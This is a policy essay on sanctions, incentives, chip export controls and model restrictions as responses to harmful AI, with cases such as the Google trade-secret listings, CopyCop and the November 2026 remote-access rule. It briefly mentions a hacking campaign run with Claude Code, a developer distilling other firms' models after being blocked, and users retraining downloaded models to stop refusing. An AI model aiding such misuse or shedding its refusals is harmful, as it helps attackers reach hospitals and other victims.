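A state that offers money for compliance can make its promise more credible by paying into a jointly managed fund before the target state acts. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without their own frontier models negotiate guarantees of access and keep alternatives such as downloadable models. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that AI agents could help states keep commitments by refusing orders that would break a treaty. Such an agent might stop an official from quietly diverting a payment, but a determined government could replace the agent.

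These safeguards make it harder to withdraw the benefit without good reason, but they can also hinder justified withdrawals. The best solution is probably to let a joint committee decide whether the target has complied, as the Montreal fund does. A sender that keeps this decision for itself can exploit the target's dependence. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has built its public services on foreign AI could be threatened with losing access over an unrelated dispute. Tech Policy Press also criticises plans that would use benefit sharing to strengthen American dominance.

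### When the reward adds to the danger

Chips are an awkward reward for AI safety because the recipient can use them to build the systems the supplier fears. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats.

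In the compliance model, such a reward increases both the incentive to comply (I) and the gain from violating (G). Suppose State B offers State A chips worth 140, but the chips raise State A's gain from violating from 100 to 160. The required chance of detection is then 160/200, or 0.8, so the larger incentive has achieved almost nothing.

Some of the nuclear evidence is encouraging. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian programmes also make a country easier to watch and give it more to lose from sanctions. Supplying chips could have the same effect if the recipient accepted monitoring and depended on further deliveries. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some bans on sales to whole countries.

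Until such checks exist, a sender can offer safer rewards. Dennis and colleagues favour digital infrastructure and AI tools for narrow purposes such as healthcare and farming. If the target insists on computing power, the sender can rent it out from data centres in its own territory. The hacking campaign that used Claude Code showed that renting does not prevent misuse, but the sender could suspend the target's account within minutes, whereas it would have to ask the target to return delivered chips.

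## Financial sanctions and bans on dealing

A financial sanction cuts the target off from money and business partners it already had, whereas withdrawing an incentive takes back something the sender offered. The usual method is a listing, in which a government publishes the name of a person, company or organisation, and everyone under its jurisdiction must then stop some or all dealings with that target.

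### How a listing works

Suppose State B wants to impose sanctions on the company in State A whose agent disrupted State B's hospitals. It first needs a domestic law that covers the conduct. In the United States, this is usually the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat and signs an order describing whom officials may add to the sanctions list. Congress can also pass a law on a particular kind of conduct. In the EU, the member governments must agree unanimously on a decision, and a matching regulation then binds banks and companies directly.

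Officials then assemble evidence that the target meets the criteria, but they do not have to prove a crime. American officials need only have reason to believe that the target qualifies, and their evidence can include secret intelligence. EU courts require a "sufficiently solid factual basis". State B could therefore list the company long before it could convict anyone. The low standard also makes mistakes more likely, and in the simple model of compliance, punishing innocent targets weakens deterrence.

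Officials normally publish a target's name on the sanctions list without warning, because the target could empty its accounts if it knew in advance. The entry includes aliases, addresses and registration numbers so that banks do not confuse the target with a similarly named company.

The asset freeze takes effect at once. The target still owns its property but cannot sell, spend or move it. A freeze covers only assets in the sender's territory or held by its citizens and companies, so it has little effect on a target that has no money in State B and sells nothing there. American freezes reach much further because many dollar payments between other countries pass through American banks. They also cover any business in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more, as the law firm Willkie (2025) explains.

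Banks carry out most of the daily enforcement of financial sanctions. They compare customers and payments with the sanctions list, freeze whatever matches and report it to the government. In the United States, they must report within ten business days. Because a bank can face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake, many also refuse lawful business that involves a listed party's country or associates, which lawyers call overcompliance.

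A licence permits something that the sanction would otherwise forbid. Officials issue specific licences to single applicants, and general licences that anyone may use, for instance to sell medicine. A wind-down licence gives the target's partners time to end their dealings with it. When the US Treasury listed the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, in October 2025, it gave the group's partners about a month. They could settle their debts, but any payment to the group had to go into a blocked account that the group could not use, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Gives Criminal-Tied Firms Deadline to Settle Affairs*.

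Finally, the target can ask to come off the list, either because the listing was wrong or because its conduct has changed. It can also go to court. American judges usually defer to the government on national security, while European judges have been more demanding. The EU listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the UN had. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the listing, partly because nobody had told him what the evidence was. The EU listed him again and lost in court again in 2013.

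If a state wants sanctions to change the target's behavior, taking the target off the sanctions list is as important as putting it on. If State B never says what the company must do to get off the list, the company has little reason to make its agents safer.

### What a listing is for

A state that imposes sanctions may want to change the target's conduct, limit its capacity to do harm, or signal to others that the conduct breaks a norm. A single asset freeze can serve all three aims, but success means something different for each.

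Sanctions can change a target's conduct only if the target is able to comply and values what it has lost. State B could tell the AI company that it will lift the freeze once the company adds a working shutdown system and passes an inspection. The criminals who ran a downloaded model are unlikely to respond to such an offer. State B may still list them to limit what they can do, since they need to rent servers and turn their ransom money into cash. This can work even if they feel no regret, provided they cannot easily replace what they lose.

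A sanction meant as a signal is aimed mainly at parties other than its target. State B might list the company so that other developers take warnings about their agents seriously. For this purpose, the stated reason for the listing matters more than the amount of money frozen. If State B says only that the company threatens its economic interests, other developers will learn nothing about due diligence.

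### The Google trade secrets listings

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. While at Google, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. Ding also founded a Chinese company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told investors it could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

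The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, requires the US government to sanction foreign people and companies that engage in, benefit from or significantly support major thefts of American trade secrets. The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding. In that case, an employee of an American defence contractor had stolen eight "zero-day exploits", ways to attack software flaws that have no fix yet.

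Zhisuan was an obvious target in October. The other four entities were the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus, which runs a programme for start-ups; two of its funds; and a management company that belongs to one of the funds. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and Ding had presented the venture at a MiraclePlus conference. The State Department treated the investment as significant support for the theft. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) points out, this does not establish that MiraclePlus itself took anything from Google.

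The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers most American financial sanctions, published the exact terms. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) gives the following restrictions for the MiraclePlus funds:

- A freeze on all their property under American jurisdiction, and a ban on all transactions with them except importing goods.
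- A ban on loans or credit from American financial institutions above $10 million in any 12 months, with a limited exception.
- A ban on foreign exchange transactions in which they have an interest, where the United States has jurisdiction.
- A similar ban on payments and transfers of credit through banks.
- A ban on Americans investing in or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt.

The freeze makes most of the other sanctions redundant. They probably overlap because the act requires the president to choose at least five sanctions from a menu of a dozen when the target is an entity. OFAC also put the names on its "menu-based" list, which is separate from its main list of blocked parties, so a bank that checked only the main list would miss them.

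OFAC issued two general licences with the listings. One carries over permissions from OFAC's existing rules on cyber-related sanctions. The other gives people until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus, the three related entities and certain businesses they majority-own, but it does not cover Zhisuan. OFAC seems to have distinguished between a company built around the stolen secrets and an investor with many unrelated partners. Start-up programmes usually take small stakes, so most of the other companies MiraclePlus has funded are probably not frozen under the 50 percent rule. American banks and investors may still be less willing to deal with them.

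The evidence of theft was unusually strong for a sanctions case because a jury had heard it. In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge acquitted Ding on the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government. Ding received a 12-month sentence. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittals, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing the convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

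The acquittals do not settle whether the Chinese state was responsible under international law, which depends on whether it instructed, directed or controlled the theft, not on Ding's motives. But a government that could not prove that Ding intended to benefit China would find it very hard to prove that China directed the theft, and the State Department did not allege that it had. Its spokesman called such theft a threat to American "economic, foreign policy, and national security interests", quoted in Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Of the three grounds of complaint, he relied on the sender's own law and interests.

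The listings came too late to change the conduct that prompted them. Ding took the last of the material in December 2023, and the FBI arrested him three months later. Freezing Zhisuan's money may limit what it can build but cannot recover knowledge already taken. The listings are most likely to affect other investors, because a Chinese fund that wants access to dollars now has a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. The government could have made this message clearer by saying what checks MiraclePlus should have carried out.

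### Fake news sites and a real sanctions list

The EU's best-known sanctions listing for disinformation made with AI is that of John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who had worked as a sheriff's deputy in Florida before fleeing to Russia in 2016. The EU sanctioned him on 15 December 2025, along with 11 other people and two organisations, over Russia's "hybrid" activities, a term that covers disinformation, cyberattacks and similar hostile acts short of open war. Kyiv Post's *Europe Targets Kremlin Disinformation, Cyber Networks in New Sanctions Push* reports that Dougan helped run CopyCop, a network of websites that imitated real news outlets and spread invented stories and AI-generated deepfakes.

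Dougan faces an asset freeze and a ban on entering or travelling through the EU, and people and companies in the EU may not provide him with funds or other economic resources. Unlike the American listings, these measures come from a sanctions framework specific to Russia. The EU created it in October 2024 for people who carry out or support Russian government actions that undermine the EU's values, security, stability, independence or integrity. By April 2026 it covered 69 people and 19 organisations, according to *Russian hybrid threats*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

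The stated ground is again mainly the sender's interests, though it includes democratic values that many other states share. A lawyer could try to argue that some of the fake stories breached the rule against intervention in elections, but would have to attribute CopyCop to Russia and show that it coerced voters or the state. The EU could impose sanctions without establishing either. The use of AI was also incidental to the legal case, since the EU could have imposed the same sanctions if Dougan had paid people to write the stories and edit the videos.

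The freeze probably does little to limit Dougan's capacity. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop wrote its articles with modified versions of Llama 3, which Meta had released for anyone to download, and ran them on its own servers, so no European company could cut off its access to the model. The EU can make it harder to pay for European web hosting or to hire people in Europe, and the listing warns readers and advertisers about the sites. These effects are useful, but they depend on hosts and readers recognising a network that can set up under a new name in an afternoon.

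### The DeepSeek order

A government can also refuse to buy from a foreign company. On 20 October 2026, a day after the trade secrets listings, the US Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated 24 July, against the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order's main requirements are that civilian agencies stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products that contain DeepSeek's technology. The order does not cover national security systems, where Congress had already restricted DeepSeek in December 2025.

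The procedure resembles a listing in some ways. A council of officials from several agencies reviews evidence about a supplier and recommends an order. Under the 2018 act behind the procedure, the supplier must receive notice, may reply and may take the case to a federal appeals court. Agencies have 60 days from when the department "issued" the order to request exceptions for critical work, and a cyber security agency within the department decides on the requests. If "issued" refers to 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order.

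This ban freezes no assets and does not stop Americans from using DeepSeek privately, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). It may cost the company almost nothing at first. The order covers 102 agencies, but there was no public sign that any of them was using DeepSeek when the order was issued, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The larger cost may fall on American software suppliers that built products on DeepSeek's free models and want to sell to the government.

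The department says the order is meant to protect its own data. Its concerns are that DeepSeek stores data in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to company systems, and that the models may contain malware or other weaknesses. It does not cite the distillation advisory that its own cyber security agency had helped publish in September. Since most of these concerns are about what could happen, the order is closer to a safety rule for government buyers than to a sanction, which responds to a target's conduct. DeepSeek could not end the order by behaving better unless it moved its servers and headquarters out of China.

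| Measure | Conduct or risk alleged | How AI was involved | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade secrets listings, October 2026 | Stealing Google's secrets, or funding the company that benefited | The secrets concerned AI computing | American law and interests |
| EU listing of Dougan, December 2025 | Supporting Russian disinformation | CopyCop published AI-generated material | The EU's security and democratic values |
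| US order on DeepSeek, July 2026, published in October | Government data could reach Chinese authorities | The banned product is an AI service | Security of American government systems |

### Has anyone faced sanctions for AI that broke international law?

No government appears to have imposed a financial sanction on the stated ground that building or running an AI system itself breached international law. The closest cases involve facial recognition.

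In July 2023 the EU sanctioned two Russian developers, NtechLab and Tevian, under its human rights sanctions regime. The Moscow authorities had used the companies' facial recognition software in the metro to find and detain protesters. The regime's criteria refer to international human rights law, so the EU was responding to an alleged breach of international law that involved AI. But the alleged breach was the arrests. The EU did not say that developing or selling the software would have been unlawful if the police had used it only to find murder suspects.

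In December 2021, the US Treasury barred Americans from trading in the shares of SenseTime, a large Chinese AI company, saying that one of its subsidiaries had developed software that could identify ethnic Uyghurs. In the order behind the ban, the president described the use of Chinese surveillance technology for repression as a threat to the United States, but did not formally accuse China of breaching a treaty. SenseTime called the accusation against it unfounded. It postponed an imminent share sale in Hong Kong, excluded American investors and raised more than $700 million before the end of the month.

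In December 2024 the Treasury also listed the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow think tank that Western authorities link to Dougan. The Treasury alleged that Russian military intelligence had helped pay for a server on which the centre ran AI tools to make disinformation about that year's American election. The allegation came close to legal attribution because it connected the conduct to a state organ, but the Treasury relied on an American order against election interference and did not allege an internationally wrongful act.

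Governments have practical reasons not to allege a breach of international law when they list a target for sanctions. The allegation would give them another point to prove, and national law is enough to freeze the money. A listing also normally needs no defence as a countermeasure, as long as it breaks no obligation to the target's state. But these listings contribute little to agreement about which uses of AI international law forbids.

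### How often sanctions work

There are too few AI cases to calculate a success rate, so the best evidence comes from sanctions over other disputes. The best-known estimate is in the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, in which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg examined 204 episodes, beginning with the First World War. They gave each episode two scores, each from one to four, for how far the sender achieved its aim and how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted nine or more as a success. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 70 episodes, or 34 percent.

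Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was a modest change in policy, such as the release of a prisoner, and about a fifth of the time when it was an end to a military adventure. An order to cut off one company's agent after a warning would be a modest demand, but asking a government to give up its most advanced AI programme would not be.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape challenged an earlier edition of the study, which had found 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted five of the 40, or about 4 percent of the 115 cases. He argued that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others, that the target had made no real concession in eight, that six were trade disputes of a kind he excluded, and that three were too unclear to judge.

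Elliott replied that Pape had asked whether sanctions can replace military force, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contribute to a result, often alongside other pressure. Both questions are reasonable, but a government looking only for peaceful tools should pay more attention to Pape's, and should expect sanctions alone to fail against a determined state.

The *Global Sanctions Data Base*, which Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers far more cases. Its first version contained 729 sanctions from 1950 to 2016, and later releases added hundreds more. The success rate rose until about 1995 and has since fallen. Financial and travel sanctions became more common over the same period, but this does not prove that they work less well than trade embargoes, because those imposing sanctions also changed their targets and demands. The researchers judged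 success largely from official statements and similar records, so governments' claims about their own policies can affect the result.

None of these totals separates the three aims of a listing. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho distinguished them in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), a study of more than 60 episodes of UN sanctions since the early 1990s. They judged the sanctions effective at coercing a change in behaviour only about 10 percent of the time, but effective at constraining the target, or at signalling a norm, in slightly more than a quarter of cases. These judgements depend on experts' opinions of what would otherwise have happened, and the Security Council deals with some of the world's hardest conflicts. Even so, the difference is large enough that State B should choose targets whose capacity it can limit, and not rely on changing their behaviour.

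Studies that count only imposed sanctions probably understate how well sanctions work. A target that expects to give in eventually does better to give in before the sanctions start. Daniel Drezner tested this idea on American cases in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). Many disputes ended after only a threat of sanctions, and targets made larger concessions in those cases than after the United States had imposed sanctions. The sanctions that are imposed therefore fall on the more stubborn targets, which lowers the measured success rate.

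A threat works only if the target believes it and knows how to avoid the penalty. In July 2026 the United States threatened to sanction firms for distillation, with no visible effect on the practice. State B would do better to give the AI company a list of safety changes, a deadline for making them, and the name of the bank regulator that will act if the company misses it.

### When the target finds a way around

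Sanctions are less effective when the target finds other banks, suppliers or customers. An owner can sell part of a business to a relative to get below the 50 percent ownership threshold. A company can trade through a front firm, or be paid through a country that does not apply the sanctions. AI developers have an additional advantage because they may still have their code after losing their company's name and bank account.

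In the simple model of compliance, detection cost a violator 120 (an incentive of 60, a sanction of 50 and 10 in reputation) against a gain of 100. Now suppose evasion halves the sanction, S, from 50 to 25. The total falls to 95, and compliance pays only if

p × 95 ≥ 100.

The chance of detection, p, would have to be about 1.05, which is impossible, so even a sender that caught every violator could not make compliance the better choice. Giving the incentive only on proof of compliance is not enough either, because the condition becomes 60 + 35p ≥ 100, which requires p to be about 1.14. For either approach to work, the sanction must retain at least 30 of its original 50, so the sender can tolerate evasion of no more than 40 percent. If evasion is higher, money spent on better detection is wasted unless the sender also reduces evasion or raises the reward.

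Sanctions also harm the sender's economy. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, simulated an end to trade between each pair of 80 economies, allowing for some evasion. In the median pair, one country lost more than four times as much as the other, relative to its size. The United States lost less than its partner in all 79 of its pairs. Ending all trade is far more drastic than listing one company, and the simulations estimate losses, not whether the target would give in. But they suggest that a small State B could easily hurt itself more than State A with a broad embargo, and should keep its own sanctions narrow or act with larger partners.

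### The cost to everyone else

Broad sanctions can kill people who had nothing to do with the dispute, by reducing incomes, public revenue and supplies of medicine. In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025, Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates with and without sanctions in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They estimated that unilateral sanctions, those without UN authorisation, were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (95 percent confidence interval about 368,000 to 761,000), roughly half of them among children under five. The links they found were strongest for economic and American sanctions, and they found no clear effect for UN sanctions.

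The main difficulty is establishing whether sanctions caused the deaths, because governments often impose them on countries already suffering from war, repression or economic collapse, which also raise death rates. Rodríguez and colleagues used several statistical methods to address this, including checks on whether mortality was already rising beforehand, but such methods can adjust only for differences that appear in the data. The study also records whether a type of sanction was in force, not how severe it was, and many poor countries' death rates are estimated from incomplete records. The study calculates the annual total by applying an average effect across very different countries, which multiplies any bias in that average.

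Earlier claims about Iraq are a reason for some caution about the Lancet estimate. In the 1990s many people believed that UN sanctions had killed half a million Iraqi children. In 2017 Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli showed that surveys taken after the 2003 invasion found no such rise in child deaths, and concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the earlier figures. The Lancet estimate could still be right, and it is reasonable to think that broad sanctions cause many deaths, without putting much weight on the exact figure.

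Freezing one AI company's accounts is much narrower than an embargo on a whole economy, so the mortality estimate should not be applied to it. But if State A's clinics use the company's software to read scans or manage prescriptions, overcautious banks and cloud providers could interrupt patients' care. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, partly because aid groups had struggled to make payments. To reduce the risk that its response to an attack on hospitals closes more of them, State B could publish a general licence for medical uses on the day it lists the company, and tell banks in writing that they will not face penalties for relying on it.

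## Restricting access to chips, computing power and AI models

An AI company that loses its supply of advanced chips will struggle to replace it, whereas one that loses its bank can often find another. The American company Nvidia designs most of the processors that developers use to train leading models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of those processors, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The governments of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore cut a state off from advanced chips together, while cutting it off from steel would require the help of dozens of exporters. State B probably makes none of these products, so it can use this tool only if one of those governments agrees to help.

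Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* why computing power is easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs buildings and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer, and regulators can count both chips and calculations. Ansari warns that the opportunity for control is shrinking as chip manufacturing spreads, while meters built into chips might take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread.

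### Controls, sanctions and blacklists

Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or services go abroad. They limit what a buyer can do regardless of its past conduct, whereas the target of a sanction could have avoided it by behaving differently.

In the simple model of compliance, suppose State A loses 80 from a permanent chip ban, whether it complies or violates. The ban then does not affect its choice, and the chance of detection, p, must still be at least 100/120, or 0.83, for it to comply. If the ban instead applies only when the sender detects a violation, the 80 adds to the sanction. A detected violator then loses 60 + 130 + 10 = 200, and p needs to be only 0.5.

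A permanent ban can still help by making a violation less rewarding. If weaker AI reduces State A's gain from 100 to 70, the threshold falls to 70/120, or about 0.58. But it falls because State A is less capable, and the ban gives State A no reason to behave better.

A blacklist of named firms can address past conduct or future risk. The main American blacklist for exports is the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed firm American goods and technology, but the listing does not freeze the firm's assets. Officials may list a firm for acting contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or for posing a risk of doing so.

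In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 140 firms to its Entity List because of the risk that they would pass technology on to others, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. These listings worked mainly as an export control, but the listing of Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, was more like a sanction. BIS listed it in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used its products for censorship and surveillance. Sandvine promised to leave 56 countries and put human rights experts in its leadership, and BIS had removed it from the list by October.

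In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. A company could then be restricted because of who owned it, regardless of its own conduct. Weeks later the United States and China agreed a trade truce, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, suspended the extension until 9 November 2026.

### American chip controls since 2022

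On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes. It also restricted China's access to the equipment and American expertise it needed to make such chips itself.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two weaknesses in the first version of the controls. Developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and the rule relied too heavily on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which manufacturers could easily adjust. Nvidia soon sold China versions of its chips with slower connections but nearly the same calculating power. In October 2023, BIS closed this gap with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which measured calculating power instead.

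The Trump administration later relaxed part of the policy. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, lets officials consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Officials previously refused such sales by default. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait, and must keep shipments to China and Macau at or below half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

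Renting computing power was a bigger gap in the controls. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance". BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world, but this did not settle whether those firms could rent chips that someone else owned.

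### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

A new US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described its purpose as stopping Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced chips in other countries. The rule does this by controlling the chips, without classifying their rental as an export.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main test. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

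"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. For comparison, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips that calculate about as fast as H100s. Computing power below the threshold is therefore enough for ordinary business use but not for training a leading model.

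Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid. Sites that share work as a single system count as one data centre. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers. The requirement still applies if the chips are put into foreign-made servers.

Data centres that were already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exclusion. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

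Some of the cost falls on businesses in these countries. Asian data centres have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The newspaper also cites an index showing that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 percent in November, from $7.72 to $7.19. Lost Chinese demand may have contributed to the fall, but rental prices change for many reasons.

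### Early effects on Z.AI and Moonshot

Reports of delays at two Chinese developers appeared within a week. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had missed this date and hoped to finish by the end of the year. One of them said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

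Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing its Kimi K3 model, as KIberblick notes, citing The Information. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so a one-year gap would put its successor in mid-2027.

The chip rule probably did not cause Z.AI's missed November date. The rule had been in force for only a week when the reports appeared, and existing data centres still had time to apply for licences. One of the Reuters sources blamed part of the delay on better safeguards against distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies run these safeguards themselves, detecting and cutting off suspicious accounts.

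Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot began using Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access. The restrictions may have slowed Moonshot's work and lowered its quality, but they did not stop the company from distilling other companies' models.

The two causes will be hard to separate because distillation and computing power can partly substitute for each other. A developer with good answers to train on needs less computing power to reach a given standard, so losing both would set it back more than the two separate losses added together. Comparing Chinese firms that relied on overseas chips with those that used chips in China would help. For now, the only evidence for the rule's effect is forecasts from unnamed people.

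### When the United States restricted models

The US government has also tried to control finished models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski link the order to fears about hacking, because an earlier preview had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

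According to Lawfare, the order came on 12 June and the models became available again on 1 July. The order showed that a government can control a model much faster than a chip, because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled and nobody had to recover anything from abroad.

The order was also poorly targeted, since it led Anthropic to cut off every user. A government that wanted to deny a model only to State A's military would need the developer to identify that military's accounts. The fraudulent accounts in the distillation dispute show how difficult this is.

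The United States has no settled policy on model exports. The Biden administration's 2025 framework created an export category for the weights of advanced models, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule abolished this category. The June order suggests that the Commerce Department can still act against a particular model, but developers now have less guidance on when it might do so.

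### Does denial slow a target?

China's best models in late 2026 were still some months behind the best American ones. The gap was clearer in hacking tests. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes ran in July. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 recent software flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20 on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

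The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' maximum ability rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. The gap seemed to be narrowing. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the test of software flaws, compared with 24 percent for the previous best downloadable model. In June, *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) had reported that Z.AI was catching up in cyber security models.

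None of this establishes whether the controls worked, since nobody knows where Chinese developers would be without them. With unlimited chips, they might have caught up, but they might also have made less effort to use chips efficiently. The strongest evidence that the controls matter comes from the developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not a lack of money. Moonshot's expectation of longer gaps between releases also suggests that the controls matter.

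Smuggling weakens the controls by an uncertain amount. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. More recently, The Information put Nvidia chip sales to China through a single channel at more than $7 billion, though this figure does not show how many of the chips were smuggled.

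Enforcement has been weak. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. Nvidia and server makers are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller intended to divert the chips, although they must investigate warning signs. The November rule also depends on what suppliers know, so it will have little effect if they can plausibly say they did not know who was renting the chips.

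China is also making more of its own chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, more advanced than the 14- or 16-nanometre chips that the controls were meant to allow. In January 2026 Z.AI said it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips. But producing one chip or one modest model is much easier than supplying a whole industry. A senior American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and China still cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. The H200 sales might slow the switch to Chinese chips, but the Institute for Security and Technology warns that they also give China computing power it would not otherwise have.

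Efficiency gains set a limit on what denial can achieve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If this continues, a target with only 1/k of the computing power it wanted reaches that level later by about

8 × log₂(k) months.

Halving a target's computing power therefore delays the target by about eight months, and cutting it to a quarter causes a delay of about 16 months. Ho and colleagues' uncertainty range for the halving time is five to 14 months, so the second delay could be 10 to 28 months. The formula assumes that the target keeps up with new methods and that only computing power limits its progress.

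On this calculation, denying access delays a dangerous capability without preventing it. But efficiency gains don't automatically let the target catch up, because the leader can use them too. Z.AI's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, is an example of what a developer may achieve with a smaller model. The company says the model's new design lets it match models three or four times as large, with 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

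A delay of a year or so could be valuable if State B uses the time to protect its hospitals, but it is worth much less if the state imposing the restrictions hopes the target will give up.

### Once the weights are public

A government can restrict chips or a hosted model because somebody still controls access to them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and neither the developer nor its government can delete the copies. American export rules generally do not apply to information that is already public. Users can also retrain a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses requests.

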